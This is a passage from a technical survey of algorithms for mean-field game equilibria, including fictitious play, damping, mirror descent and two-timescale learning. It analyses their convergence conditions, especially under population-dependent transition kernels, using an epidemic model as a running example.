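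Guo and Laurière prove a version for any number of states. Let F be the undamped update and G(μ) = μ − F(μ) the amount by which a population fails to reproduce itself. They assume that, for all μ and μ',

⟨G(μ) − G(μ'), μ − μ'⟩ ≥ m ‖μ − μ'‖² and ‖G(μ) − G(μ')‖ ≤ M ‖μ − μ'‖,

with m positive and distances measured in the ordinary Euclidean way. Damped iteration is then a contraction whenever α < 2m/M². They illustrate the difference with agents who choose between two actions by a softmax rule. If each action becomes less attractive as more people choose it, a small enough weight always works. If it becomes more attractive and the effect is strong enough, the even split is an equilibrium that damping cannot stabilise.

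Light shows that no single weight guarantees convergence in all games, even when agents overshoot. His example has two states, one action and a damped one-period update. If y is the share in state 2, everybody moves to state 2 with probability ½ + λ(½ − y), cut off at 0 and 1, where λ is a positive constant. The equilibrium is y = ½, and each round multiplies a small deviation from it by 1 − α(1 + λ). The deviation therefore fails to shrink once λ reaches 2/α − 1, which is 19 for a weight of α = 0.1. At λ = 20, the share ends up alternating between about 0.474 and 0.526. The iteration would converge with a smaller weight, but a larger λ would make it fail again. Fictitious play avoids this problem because its weights eventually fall below any threshold.

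In the epidemic with exact best responses, the self-consistent update jumps from 0.8 to 0 at the threshold of 0.1056, so the slope there is infinite and no constant weight satisfies the condition. With α = 0.1, a share just below the threshold moves to 0.9 × 0.1056 + 0.1 × 0.8, or about 0.175, and a share just above it moves to about 0.095. The share stays between these limits and settles into a six-round cycle, rising from 0.101 to 0.171 in the one round of full contact and falling back over the other five.

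A smaller weight narrows the band proportionally. With a weight of 0.01, the band runs from about 0.105 to 0.113, so the population appears to have converged. But the latest policy still alternates between full contact and none, so its exploitability is no better than without damping.

Damping works much better on the regularised epidemic, where the policy is a continuous function of the infected share. At temperature 1 the loop has a slope of −4.8, and any weight below 0.34 stabilises the equilibrium. At temperature 0.1 the slope is −61, and the weight has to be below about 0.032. The latest policy and the population then both approach the regularised equilibrium, where the policy's exploitability is 0.23, compared with 6.6 at the lowest temperature that converges without damping. Damping therefore removes most of the conflict between convergence and accuracy in this game, but it takes more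 rounds.

### Monotonicity as aversion to crowds

Fictitious play has a convergence theorem that needs neither a contraction nor a smoothed policy. It rests on a condition that Lasry and Lions introduced to prove that equilibria are unique. The reward must split into two parts, r(s,a,μ) = ψ(s,a) + g(s,μ), and for any two populations μ and μ' the second part must satisfy

Σₛ (μ(s) − μ'(s)) (g(s,μ) − g(s,μ')) ≤ 0.

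When the population changes from μ' to μ, some states gain people and others lose them. The condition requires rewards to move in the opposite direction on average, weighted by these gains and losses, so states that gain people tend to become less attractive. The crowding penalty in the beach bar problem, g(s,μ) = −αμ(s) with α > 0, satisfies the condition because the weighted sum of reward changes is −α times a sum of squares. Magnino and colleagues reverse the sign in a variant with two bars, where people like company. The condition then fails, and for suitable parameters there is one equilibrium with everybody at the left bar and another with everybody at the right.

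The definition also requires a kernel that does not depend on μ. This is easy to overlook because the inequality involves only rewards. The reward in the epidemic does not depend on μ, so g is zero and the inequality holds trivially, yet the game has two equilibria. Magnino and colleagues accordingly define the monotone class to exclude every kernel-coupled game.

### Why fictitious play reduces exploitability

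*Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games* (Perrin, Perolat and colleagues, 2020) gives a short convergence proof for a version with a continuum of rounds, where the average changes smoothly, first for finite horizons and then for discounted games. *Finite mean field games* (2018) had already proved convergence with discrete rounds under a similar monotonicity assumption, for games with finitely many states and periods.

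For the discounted case, fix a starting distribution μ₀ and let z(s,a) be the share of an agent's discounted lifetime spent in state s taking action a. These shares satisfy a flow equation,

Σₐ z(s',a) = (1−γ) μ₀(s') + γ Σₛ Σₐ z(s,a) P(s'|s,a).

Conversely, any non-negative z that solves the equation belongs to the policy π(a|s) = z(s,a) / Σₐ' z(s,a'). The agent's payoff per period, meaning the discounted total times 1 − γ, is Σ z(s,a) r(s,a,μ), which is linear in z. The population distribution in this version of the game is μ(s) = Σₐ z(s,a).

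Let z be the average after t rounds, μ its population, and b the shares of a best response to μ. Averaging moves z towards b at the rate dz/dt = (b − z)/t. The exploitability per period is

φ = Σₛ Σₐ (b(s,a) − z(s,a)) r(s,a,μ),

and it changes for two reasons.

**The average moves towards the best response.** This raises the payoff of the averaged policy at the rate Σ (dz/dt) r. Since dz/dt = (b − z)/t, that rate is φ/t, and the movement lowers φ at the same rate.

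As the population moves, the rewards change, and so does the best response b. Because b was already optimal, a small change in it has no first-order effect on the best attainable payoff. Only the direct effect of the changing rewards remains, Σ (b − z)(dr/dt), which equals t Σ (dz/dt)(dr/dt). The part of the reward that depends on μ does not depend on the action, so summing over actions gives t Σₛ (dμ(s)/dt)(dg(s,μ)/dt). Monotonicity, applied to the population at two neighbouring moments, makes this sum zero or negative.

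Together these give dφ/dt ≤ −φ/t, so t·φ never increases and φ(t) ≤ φ(1)/t. The argument holds even if best responses jump from one round to the next.

Three steps need a kernel that does not depend on μ:

- The averaged shares z must be the shares of an actual policy. They are, if every round's shares solve the same linear flow equation.
- The set of available shares must not change while μ moves. Under kernel coupling it does, and the derivative of the best payoff gains the term γ Σ b(s,a) Σₛ' (dP(s'|s,a,μ)/dt) V(s'), where V is the optimal value against μ. The payoff of the averaged policy gains a similar term with its own shares and values. Nothing in the monotonicity condition determines the sign of the difference.
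- A lone best responder must end up with the same shares as a whole population that follows the same policy. Just below the threshold in the epidemic, one agent who always has contact would be infected about 34.5 per cent of the time in the long run. If everybody does the same, the infected share rises to 80 per cent.

Even under reward coupling, the theorem does not directly apply to stationary equilibria. The discounted proof defines the population as a discounted average over time from a fixed starting distribution, not as the policy's stationary distribution. For an irreducible chain, the two converge as γ approaches 1, but they can differ greatly when agents are impatient or rarely move. Stationary equilibria can also fail to be unique for this reason. In the game with a high cost of switching between two states, every distribution is an equilibrium even though the reward is strictly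 monotone and the kernel is fixed.

### How fast it is in practice

A bound of 1/t means that each further digit of accuracy takes ten times as many rounds. For discrete rounds, Perrin and colleagues conjecture a slower bound of 1/√t, although exploitability in their exact computations fell at about 1/t. Those computations included a beach bar game with 100 positions and a discounted version with γ = 0.9.

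One of their test games has kernel coupling, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Each agent drifts towards the population's mean position, chooses a push of its own, and earns more the closer it stays to the mean. Exploitability still fell at close to 1/t, but the coupling in this game is unusually harmless. The kernel depends on μ only through the mean, and the drift towards the mean cancels when summed over the population. If agents expect the mean to stay put, each agent's best push is proportional to its distance from the mean, so the pushes cancel too. The mean therefore stays fixed, and every round of fictitious play uses the same kernel, apart from the effects of rounding and the edges of the grid.

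Wu, Laurière and colleagues (2024), in *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list the practical drawbacks of fictitious play. Every round requires a full best response, which takes a lot of computation in a large game. Each new response also gets a smaller weight in the average, so progress becomes very slow after a moderate number of rounds.

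### Monotonicity conditions that allow kernel coupling

*On monotonicity conditions for Mean Field Games* (2022) notes that Lasry–Lions monotonicity is sufficient but not necessary for uniqueness, and proposes two other conditions. The closest result for kernel coupling with finitely many states is in *A uniqueness result for finite-state mean field games with non-separable Hamiltonian* by Cecchin, Di Persio and Fraccarolo (2026). They work in continuous time with a finite horizon. An agent in state x moves to state y at a rate α_y + b(x,μ), where the agent chooses α_y at a quadratic cost and the population determines b.

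The usual uniqueness proof takes two supposed equilibria, multiplies the difference in their values by the difference in their populations, and shows that the product can only fall over time. Population-dependent rates add a term of unknown sign. Cecchin and colleagues outweigh it by strengthening monotonicity. Since their agents minimise a cost f, crowd aversion means that f rises where the population rises, and they require

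Σₓ (f(x,μ) − f(x,μ')) (μ(x) − μ'(x)) ≥ C ‖μ − μ'‖²,

with C > d(d−1)(9L² + 2DL).

Here d is the number of states, L measures how strongly b responds to the population, and D is the largest difference in value between two states. Stronger coupling requires agents to dislike crowds more for other reasons. This requirement also grows quickly with the number of states, by a factor of 45 from 2 states to 10 if L and D stay the same. In addition, the sensitivity of b in state x must vanish as any other state empties. The paper gives the square of the product of the other states' shares as an example.

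The epidemic falls far short of the condition because its reward contains no aversion to crowds, which makes C zero. It also has two equilibria, so no uniqueness theorem can apply to it. Uniqueness alone would not make an algorithm converge either. Light's one-action game has a single equilibrium, but damped iteration fails to reach it. Cecchin and colleagues prove only uniqueness, so their condition does not yet provide a counterpart to the theorem on fictitious play.

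### The averaging identity

The first of the three steps in the proof has an exact counterpart for stationary distributions. Take policies π₁, …, πₙ with stationary distributions μ₁, …, μₙ, and let zᵢ(s,a) = μᵢ(s)πᵢ(a|s) be the share of the population in state s taking action a. With a fixed kernel, each zᵢ satisfies

Σₐ zᵢ(s',a) = Σₛ Σₐ zᵢ(s,a) P(s'|s,a).

Averaging these equations over i gives the same equation for the averaged shares z̄. The averaged population μ̄ is therefore a stationary distribution of the policy

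π̄(a|s) = Σᵢ μᵢ(s) πᵢ(a|s) / Σᵢ μᵢ(s).

The weights matter because a policy's weight in each state should be proportional to the number of people in that state under the policy. In the version of the epidemic with a contaminated well, suppose the fixed risk from contact is 0.05. The infected share is then 1/3 under full contact and 0 under no contact, so the average is 1/6. Averaged over the two rounds, 5/6 of the population is susceptible, and 1/3 is both susceptible and having contact, so the weighted policy has a contact probability of (1/3)/(5/6) = 0.4. New infections under this policy are 5/6 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 1/60 of the population, which equals recoveries of 0.1 × 1/6. An unweighted average of the policies would give a contact probability of 0.5 and an infected share of 0.2 instead of 1/6.

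Under kernel coupling, each round has its own transition probabilities. Averaging the flow equations now gives

μ̄(s') = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₛ Σₐ zᵢ(s,a) P(s'|s,a,μᵢ),

whereas stationarity of μ̄ under π̄ would require

μ̄(s') = Σₛ Σₐ z̄(s,a) P(s'|s,a,μ̄).

The two right-hand sides generally differ, because the average of a product is not generally the product of the averages. Guo and Laurière, whose framework allows kernel coupling, warn that the averaged policy may not reproduce the averaged population, and they advise treating the population as the main output. Magnino and colleagues use the weighted formula for all their games, including those with kernel coupling.

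### The right population with the wrong policy

In the epidemic, fictitious play converges to the endemic infected share, 0.1056. When the averaged share is below this value, the next response adds a population with 80 per cent infected to the average, and when it is above, the next response adds a healthy population. The average settles because the steps shrink like 1/k. This assumes that each computation of the stationary population starts from the current average, which always contains some infection.

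For the average to be 0.1056, full contact has to occur in 0.1056/0.8, or about 13.2 per cent, of the rounds. Only a fifth of the population is susceptible in those rounds, while everybody is susceptible in the rest. The weighted formula therefore gives susceptible people a contact probability of

0.132 × 0.2 / (0.132 × 0.2 + 0.868) ≈ 0.0295.

The equilibrium contact probability is 0.2236. The infection needs a contact probability above 0.2 to sustain itself, so at 0.0295 it dies out. People who follow this policy in a healthy population earn 0.0295 per period, or about 0.3 in total, when they could safely earn 10. The exploitability is therefore about 9.7, almost as bad as the 10 for avoiding contact altogether. Dropping the weights raises the contact probability to 0.132, which is still too low to sustain the infection, and lowers the exploitability to about 8.7.

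Averaging loses infections because it preserves the amount of contact but not the fact that all of it took place during severe outbreaks. On average over the rounds, 2.64 per cent of the population is susceptible and having contact. In the actual rounds, this group faced an infection risk of 0.4 because 80 per cent of the population was infected at the time. New infections therefore averaged 1.06 per cent of the population, exactly enough to balance recoveries. At the averaged infected share, the same group would face a risk of only 0.053, and new infections would offset about an eighth of recoveries.

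Measuring only the gain from deviating would not reveal the error. When the infected share is 0.1056, both actions are equally good, so the averaged policy is a best response to the averaged population and the measured gain is close to zero. The error appears only when one recomputes the population that the averaged policy produces, or checks whether the averaged population stays the same after one period.

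### Recovering the mixture

We can still use the accurate population to find the policy. The two actions tie at the averaged share, so any contact probability c is optimal, but infections balance recoveries only when c is 0.2236.

In a larger game, the same calculation is a linear program. We fix μ̄ in the reward and the kernel, find the actions that are optimal against it up to a small tolerance, and solve for shares z(s,a) that use only these actions, sum to μ̄(s) in each state, and balance the flows into and out of each state under P(s'|s,a,μ̄). These are the conditions from the existence proof, but with the population known. If no exact solution exists, the program can minimise the imbalance.

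The tolerance is necessary because the averaged population is never exactly at a tie. The value of c also needs to be precise. Near the endemic equilibrium, an error of 0.001 in c can raise the exploitability by about 0.2, because a small change in contact greatly changes how much infection persists.

With more than two states, the averaged population itself may be wrong. If fictitious play keeps switching between two policies, its average lies on the straight line between their stationary distributions. The stationary distributions of mixtures of the policies generally form a curve between the same end points, and an equilibrium has to lie on that curve. With two states, both lie on the same line, so the problem does not arise in the epidemic example. In other games, the linear program may find no mixture that balances, but this at least reveals the problem.

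A more direct repair changes the populations that enter the average. Step 2 now keeps the kernel frozen at μ̄ₖ and takes the stationary distribution of the best response under that kernel. As the average settles, successive rounds use almost the same kernel, and the averaging identity becomes accurate again. Near the threshold in the epidemic, a full-contact round now contributes an infected share of 0.345 instead of 0.8. Such rounds make up 30.6 per cent of the total, and the weighted policy has a contact probability of 0.306 × 0.655/0.894, the correct value of 0.2236.

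This holds generally if the averaged population converges to some μ\* and the rewards and kernel are continuous. Each round's shares balance under a kernel that approaches P(s'|s,a,μ\*), so the averaged shares balance under P(s'|s,a,μ\*) in the limit. Each round uses only actions optimal against a population close to μ\*, so the limiting mixture uses only actions optimal against μ\* itself. Any limit of the averaged shares is therefore an equilibrium. The method also replaces the nonlinear equation for the stationary distribution with a linear system. It does not ensure that the averaged population converges, and in games with many states convergence remains an assumption.

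Damping the one-period update has a similar effect, since the population then barely moves between rounds. With a weight of 0.1, the infected share in the epidemic stays between about 0.1045 and 0.109, and agents choose full contact in about 23 per cent of rounds, close to the equilibrium probability. Weights of 1/k would be a poor choice here because the share falls by only a tenth per period without contact. Under those weights it would shrink like k^(−0.1) and take hundreds of millions of rounds to fall from 0.8 to the threshold.

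One can also average the policies and recompute the population from the averaged policy. In *Learning controls in mean field games*, Meynard (2026) has players average the controls they have observed, work out the population these would produce, and respond to that population, so policy and population are consistent in every round. Meynard proves convergence for potential games, in which the equilibrium conditions are the first-order conditions of a single optimisation problem for the whole population. The proof assumes convex costs and continuous time. It does not cover kernel coupling, because the population in the model does not affect how an agent moves.

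The idea nevertheless works in the epidemic. When the averaged contact probability is above 0.2236, the recomputed infected share is above the threshold, so the next response is no contact. When the average is below 0.2236, the next response is full contact. The average converges to 0.2236 with an error of at most about 0.8/k, and after 1,000 rounds its exploitability is below about 0.06. This again depends on choosing the stationary distribution with infection whenever there is one. In a larger game, recomputing the population means solving the nonlinear stationary equation in every round, which can be computationally hard.

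Averaging policies is simple when they are tables of probabilities. Wu and colleagues point out that it is much harder when neural networks represent the policies, because averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their outputs. They use mirror descent instead, which accumulates action values from round to round.

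## Partial updates: policy iteration, mirror descent, and learning policy and population together from samples

The schemes so far compute a full best response, with or without an entropy bonus, before they update the population. The update then makes much of that computation out of date. Partial updates instead improve the policy only a little in each round. This takes less computation, and if the change is small enough, it also removes the jumps that cause plain iteration to cycle. Partial updates are hard to avoid when the reward and the kernel are unknown, because an agent learns the values of its actions gradually while the population changes.

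### Policy iteration

For a single agent, policy iteration alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Evaluation computes Q^{π,μ}(s,a), the value of taking action a in state s and following π afterwards while the population stays frozen at μ:

Q^{π,μ}(s,a) = r(s,a,μ) + γ Σₛ' P(s'|s,a,μ) Σₐ' π(a'|s') Q^{π,μ}(s',a').

There is no maximum in this equation, so it is a linear system. In the version for stationary games that Magnino and colleagues use, a round has three steps:

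1. Evaluate the current policy against its own population, Qₖ = Q^{πₖ,μₖ}.
2. Let πₖ₊₁ take an action with the highest Qₖ in each state.
3. Let μₖ₊₁ be the stationary distribution of πₖ₊₁.

When the decision problem is fixed, step 2 never makes the policy worse in any state. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so the process must end at an optimal one. Guo and Laurière point out that this argument fails in a mean-field game because step 3 changes the decision problem.

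In the epidemic, if a small infection always returns, policy iteration alternates between infected shares of 0.8 and 0, as self-consistent iteration does. Yet each new policy is better than the old one against the current population.

Evaluating the policy instead of solving for the best response makes no difference here. If susceptible agents choose contact with probability c, the evaluation gives contact an advantage over no contact of

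A = (0.19 − 1.8x) / (0.19 + 0.45cx).

The sign of A depends only on whether the infected share x is below 19/180 (about 0.1056). The exact best response has the same threshold, so one improvement step produces the best response.

Boltzmann policy iteration replaces step 2 with a softmax of Qₖ at temperature τ. In the epidemic, it converges only for τ above about 2.8, where the infected share is about 0.36. Regularised best responses need almost the same temperature, so Boltzmann policy iteration saves computation in each round but still sacrifices as much accuracy to converge. Magnino and colleagues also list a smoothed version, which keeps the greedy policy and averages the new population with the old one. Like damping, this limits swings in the population, but the policy still changes abruptly.

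### Online mirror descent

Online mirror descent keeps the evaluation step but adds up the action values from all rounds:

Q̄ₖ₊₁ = Q̄ₖ + αQₖ, πₖ₊₁(a|s) ∝ exp(Q̄ₖ₊₁(s,a)/τ).

The population then moves to the stationary distribution of πₖ₊₁, as before. Writing η for α/τ, we can express the same rule without the running sum:

πₖ₊₁(a|s) ∝ πₖ(a|s) exp(ηQₖ(s,a)).

Only the ratio η matters, so τ affects how fast the policy changes but, unlike the earlier temperature, does not favour randomising. The new policy maximises the expected value of Qₖ minus 1/η times its relative entropy to the old policy. Prior descent uses the same kind of penalty but changes the reference policy only after a complete inner iteration, whereas mirror descent changes it every round.

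The greedy rule depends only on which action ranks first, while the mirror descent update also depends on the size of its lead. In the epidemic, each round adds ηA to the log-odds of contact, log(c/(1−c)). Near the threshold, A is close to zero, so the policy hardly moves, whereas the greedy policy would jump from one extreme to the other. The log-odds stop changing only when A is exactly zero, so the endemic equilibrium of the original game is a rest point, with no bias from regularisation.

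Whether the iteration reaches this point depends on η. Near the equilibrium, a rise of 0.01 in the contact probability lowers the advantage of contact by about 0.36, because infection settles at a higher level. One round therefore multiplies a small error in the log-odds by about 1 − 6.2η, so the error shrinks if η is below about 0.32. With η = 0.1 and a uniform initial policy, the infected share falls from 0.60 to 0.53, 0.43, 0.32, 0.22 and 0.15. It then dips to about 0.10 before approaching 0.1056 as infected agents learn that contact does them no harm. The latest policy converges, so the method doesn't need to average policies or recover a mixture afterwards. With η = 1, the share keeps jumping between 0 and values as high as 0.5.

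These results again assume that the computation always finds the stationary distribution with infection when there is one. If the population instead moves only one period per policy update, iterations that start near the endemic equilibrium converge to it when η is below about 0.16. The infected share and the policy spiral slowly toward their equilibrium values, and at η = 0.05 the error takes about 170 rounds to halve.

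### Where the convergence proof needs a fixed kernel

Pérolat and colleagues introduced this form of online mirror descent for games with finitely many states. Guo and Laurière cite the Pérolat group's proof that it converges under monotonicity. As with fictitious play, that result does not cover kernel coupling. We can see why from a short argument for very small steps.

Take the discounted setting of the fictitious play proof, where the starting distribution is fixed and μ(s) is the share of an agent's discounted lifetime spent in s. Let (π\*,μ\*) be an equilibrium, and measure the distance from the current policy π to it by

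W = Σₛ μ\*(s) Σₐ π\*(a|s) log(π\*(a|s)/π(a|s)).

As the policy moves, W falls at a rate proportional to

Σₛ μ\*(s) Σₐ (π\*(a|s) − π(a|s)) Q^{π,μ}(s,a).

With a fixed kernel, this sum is exactly what one agent would gain per period by switching from π to π\* while the population stays at μ. The gain would be non-negative if the population were at μ\*, because π\* is a best response to μ\*. Moving the population from μ\* to μ changes the gain by

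Σₛ (μ\*(s) − μ(s)) (g(s,μ) − g(s,μ\*)),

where g is the part of the reward that depends on the population. Monotonicity makes this change non-negative too, so W never rises.

Both steps fail when the transition kernel depends on the population. An agent who follows π\* while the population is at μ faces different transition probabilities than it would at μ\*. It therefore does not spend its time in the proportions μ\*, and the sum is no longer the gain from switching. The gain also changes through the kernel, and monotonicity of the reward does not determine the direction of that change.

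Even with a fixed kernel, a proof for very small steps does not cover an algorithm that takes finite ones. Guo and Laurière note that the discrete version needs its own analysis, with conditions on the step size, and that convergence results for policy iteration require extra structure such as monotonicity, smoothing or contraction. In the epidemic, mirror descent works without any of these guarantees, but only because more contact leads to more infection, which makes contact less attractive. If contact became more attractive as it became more common, mirror descent would move away from a mixed equilibrium however small the step.

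### Sampling from a kernel that moves

When the reward and the kernel are unknown, an agent can estimate action values from its own experience. In Q-learning, an agent that takes action a in state s, receives r and arrives in s' makes the update

Q(s,a) ← (1 − β) Q(s,a) + β (r + γ maxₐ' Q(s',a')).

If the population is held fixed, this converges to the optimal action values, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size β shrinks at a suitable rate. If the population moves, old samples come from a different decision problem. Under reward coupling only the sampled rewards go out of date, but under kernel coupling the transitions do too. For example, when the infected share falls from 0.8 to 0.106, the risk of infection from one contact falls from 40 to about 5 per cent, and an agent that still gives weight to the earlier infections will avoid contact for too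 long.

The error depends on how fast the population moves relative to the estimate. With step size β, the estimate is roughly an average over the last 1/β visits to the state and action. If the population moves a distance δ between visits, the estimate lags by about δ/β. The earlier bound on optimal values converts this lag into an error in value. The bound's kernel term grows with the square of the effective horizon, so the population may have to move more slowly when agents are more patient.

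The agent also cannot solve this by forgetting old observations faster. Estimating a 5.3 per cent risk with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 2,000 observed contacts, and a real epidemic would change long before a single agent had collected that many.

### Two speeds

The two-timescale remedy updates both estimates continually, one much faster than the other. The slow estimate barely changes while the fast one adjusts, so the fast one stays close to the solution for the slow one's current value, and the slow one moves as if the fast one had already converged. To find a game equilibrium, the policy has to be fast and the population slow, since a best response takes the population as given.

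In the epidemic model, updating the population more slowly keeps the endemic equilibrium stable at lower temperatures. Suppose the policy is always the entropy-regularised best response, and each update moves the population only a fraction b of the way towards its next-period value. With b = 0.1, the equilibrium is stable down to a temperature of about 0.004, compared with 0.04 for full one-period updates. At 0.004, the bound on the bias is below 0.03. Lowering the temperature makes the policy more sensitive to the population, and the smaller population updates offset this.

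*Oracle-free Reinforcement Learning in Mean-Field Games along a Single Sample Path*, by Zaman, Koppel, Bhatt and Başar (2022), turns the idea into an algorithm called Sandbox learning. One simulated agent moves through the states without restarting. The algorithm uses the agent's path to learn action values by Q-learning and to estimate the transition matrix by counting transitions. The policy moves towards a softmax of the action values, plus some random exploration, and the population estimate moves towards the distribution that the estimated matrix gives for the next period.

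The algorithm runs for K episodes of T steps each. For the stated guarantee, the policy's step size in episode k is proportional to k^(−0.01) and the population's to k^(−0.5). If both start equal, the population's step is about a tenth of the policy's by the hundredth episode. Both step sizes also shrink within each episode, so quickly that most samples come from nearly the same kernel. An error of ε requires K and T each to be of order ε⁻². The total number of samples is then of order ε⁻⁴, so reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes 10,000 times as many samples.

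The paper's experiments do not test the most difficult part of this. They use a five-by-five grid where crowding lowers the reward but does not affect the transition kernel. The step sizes for the policy and population also decay at similar rates, with exponents of 0.55 and 0.6, so after 300 episodes the population's step size is still three quarters of the policy's. The run converged after about 15 million samples.

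### When the population is the fast variable

Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière (2022) developed a learning method that solves either a game or a cooperative problem, depending on the ratio of the speeds at which it updates the population and the policy. Zaman and colleagues note that updating the population quickly and the policy slowly gives the solution of the mean-field control problem, in which a planner chooses one policy for everybody and takes into account how the population responds.

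In the epidemic example, the planner's solution and the game equilibrium have similar policies but very different rewards. Suppose again that a small infection always returns. A planner would set the contact probability of susceptible agents at 0.2, the highest level at which the disease cannot sustain itself, and the average agent's discounted total reward would be 2. At the game equilibrium, the contact probability is 0.224 and the average total is about −2.2. Agents have no reason to keep to the planner's policy, because with nobody infected, full contact would earn 10.

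If the population has time to settle after every change of policy, a learner can compare policies by what everybody earns once infection has adjusted, which leads towards 0.2. If the population barely moves while the policy adapts, an agent compares actions at a given infection risk and ignores its own effect on others, which leads towards 0.224.

However, changing the update speeds alone cannot switch the method from an equilibrium to the planner's optimum. If action values are updated with the ordinary Bellman equation and the population follows the current policy, both updates are zero only at equilibria of the game, whatever the step sizes. Reversing the speeds can therefore affect only which equilibrium the method reaches and whether it converges. To reach the planner's optimum, the learned values must also include how a change of policy affects the population.

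### Policy mirror ascent with many agents

Slowing the population requires control over it, so sandbox learning must set the simulator's population distribution at every step. Yardim and colleagues object that this is often impossible, since one can't arrange thousands of drivers in a chosen configuration before observing the traffic. Their policy mirror ascent method controls only the policies of the N agents that make up the population.

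All agents start with the same policy and repeat the following:

1. They keep the policy fixed while one of them estimates its action values, waiting several periods between updates so that its state and the population can settle.
2. They all adopt the policy that, in each state, maximises

Σₐ u(a) q(s,a) + h(u) − (1/2η) Σₐ (u(a) − π(a|s))².

Here q(s,a) is the estimated value of action a in state s, h is a strongly concave bonus such as entropy, and the last term penalises moving away from the current policy π. This penalty vanishes at a fixed point, so for any η the fixed points are exactly the equilibria of the game with the bonus. Online mirror descent penalises relative entropy instead of squared distance. Yardim and colleagues chose squared distance because for general penalties it is hard to show that the update is Lipschitz continuous in the old policy.

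Small policy steps are not what makes their proof work. They bound the contraction factor of the exact update by

L_q/ρ + 1/(ηρ),

where ρ measures the curvature of the bonus and L_q the sensitivity of the action values to the policy, including its effect through the population. The bound can be below 1 only if ρ exceeds L_q, and it improves as η grows. In the limit of large η, the penalty disappears and the rule becomes a regularised form of Boltzmann policy iteration. The contraction therefore comes from strong regularisation, as in the theorems for regularised best responses, and the bias remains.

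The gain is in the number of time steps. The policy needs only about log(1/ε) updates, and each evaluation takes about ε⁻² observations with a logarithmic waiting time between them. The total is of order ε⁻² time steps, up to logarithmic factors, but the finite population adds an error of order 1/√N. Zaman and colleagues reply that reducing this error to ε takes about ε⁻² agents, so the total number of agent-steps is again ε⁻⁴. Both counts are correct. Time steps matter when the agents are real or simulated in parallel, and agent-steps matter when one computer simulates the agents one by one.

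Waiting for the population to settle can also take a lot of computation, because some populations settle slowly, as the one in the epidemic does under the endemic equilibrium policy.

Yardim and colleagues also let each agent learn only from its own experience. The agents' policies then diverge by chance, although the theory requires them to be nearly identical. Keeping them close requires each evaluation to be more accurate, which raises the bound to ε^(−2−a), where a depends on the game and is zero if the game is smooth enough.

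### One loop and one speed

A single loop can update the policy and the population at the same speed. An early example, *Provable Fictitious Play for General Mean-Field Games* (2020), updates both in every iteration with constant step sizes. It proves that the error falls like T^(−1/5) in the number of iterations T, up to logarithmic factors. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes about 100,000 times as many iterations.

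A more recent method has a much better rate. Zhang, Chen and Di (2025), in *Stochastic Semi-Gradient Descent for Learning Mean Field Games with Population-Aware Function Approximation*, treat the action values Q and the population estimate M as one long vector, because together they determine the transition probabilities of the learning agent. After each move from s to s', with a' as the next action, both parts change with the same step size α:

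Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) − α [Q(s,a) − r − γQ(s',a')],

M ← M − α (M − e(s')),

where e(s') is the distribution that puts everybody in s'. The policy is a smooth function of Q, such as a softmax.

The second line makes M a running average of the states the agent has visited. If the step is small, M moves towards the stationary distribution of the chain with the kernel frozen at M. The method is therefore a gradual form of frozen-kernel iteration and does not require solving the nonlinear stationary equation.

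Their argument for treating Q and M as one vector is geometric. Let m and q be the distances of M and Q from equilibrium. Leaving out constants, the expected update changes the squared errors in proportion to at most

−m² + Lm(m + q) for the population, and −q² + Lq(m + q) for the values,

where L measures how strongly the two affect each other. If one error is large, it can push the other estimate in the wrong direction. With L = 0.2, m = 1 and q = 10, the bound for the population is +1.2, so M may move away from equilibrium. The bound for the values is −78, however, so the combined error falls. In general, the two bounds add up to at most −(1 − 2L)(m² + q²), which is negative whenever L is below one half.

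Under a condition of this kind, Zhang and colleagues prove that about ε⁻² samples are enough, up to a logarithmic factor. For finite games, the bound also grows with the number of state-action pairs and with the fourth power of the effective horizon, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by 10,000 if everything else stays the same.

The experiments support the single-loop method more than they support the theorem. When the authors ran alternating updates with the same total number of samples, convergence improved steadily as they shortened the inner loops, and alternating with one step per loop is the same as the single-loop method. But they used nearly greedy policies and say that these runs did not enforce the regularisation that the theorem may require.

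Following a single agent creates a further problem in the epidemic, because the agent's own health is the only evidence of how common the disease is. Suppose the estimated infected share is 0.106, and the agent has just recovered and keeps using the equilibrium contact probability. While the agent stays healthy, the estimate decays, and so does the agent's simulated risk of infection. With a step size of α = 0.01, there is a 31 per cent chance that the agent never catches the disease again and the estimate falls to zero. With α = 0.001, the chance is below 1 in 100,000. The step size must therefore be small enough for the running average to cover many illnesses.

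### Contraction under every policy

Most of these guarantees assume that one population update brings any two distributions closer together, whatever policy everyone follows. Yardim and colleagues state this assumption explicitly as L < 1 and identify it in earlier work. Guo and colleagues, Xie and colleagues (2021) and Zaman and colleagues require d₁d₂ + d₃ < 1, which implies the assumption because d₃ is the contraction factor for a fixed policy. The conditions of Anahtarci and colleagues imply it for a restricted set of smooth policies. Cui and Koeppl instead assume that the stationary distribution is available and Lipschitz continuous in the policy.

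Zaman and colleagues nevertheless present their assumptions as weaker than those of Yardim and colleagues. They require only that, for the relevant populations, some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other, and they mention congestion games where always moving to a neighbouring cell makes the chain periodic. But with a fixed kernel, a periodic chain can keep two groups of agents apart forever. Then d₃ is at least 1 and their own contraction assumption fails, so the weaker condition on movement does not help in such a game.

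Requiring the population update to contract in one period excludes most games in which agents move across a map. If two agents are too far apart to reach the same cell in one period, their next-state distributions do not overlap, so two populations concentrated at those places are as far apart after the update as before. In the grid game that Zaman and colleagues used, d₃ is at least 1 under a policy that keeps agents in opposite corners near those corners. The algorithm still converged in that game, so the assumption is not necessary for convergence, but the theorem does not explain why it converged.

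Zhang and colleagues avoid this restriction. They assume that, for every frozen population and every policy the method can produce, the influence of the chain's starting state decays at a uniform geometric rate. The decay may take many periods, so movement on a map is allowed. They also require the kernel, the reward and the policy to respond weakly enough to changes in the estimates, with a stricter limit when the decay is slow. Butkovsky's comparison of K_μ with the overlap ω similarly weighs feedback against the rate of decay. The epidemic satisfies the first requirement, since recovery alone makes the starting state's influence decay in every frozen chain, but it cannot satisfy the second, because the theorem implies a unique equilibrium and the epidemic has two at every temperature.

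| Method | How policy and population move | Main restriction | Order of samples for error ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaman and colleagues | One loop, population slower | Whole loop contracts | ε⁻⁴ |
| Yardim and colleagues | Population settles between policy updates | Population update contracts under every policy, strong regularisation | ε⁻² time steps, plus an error of 1/√N |
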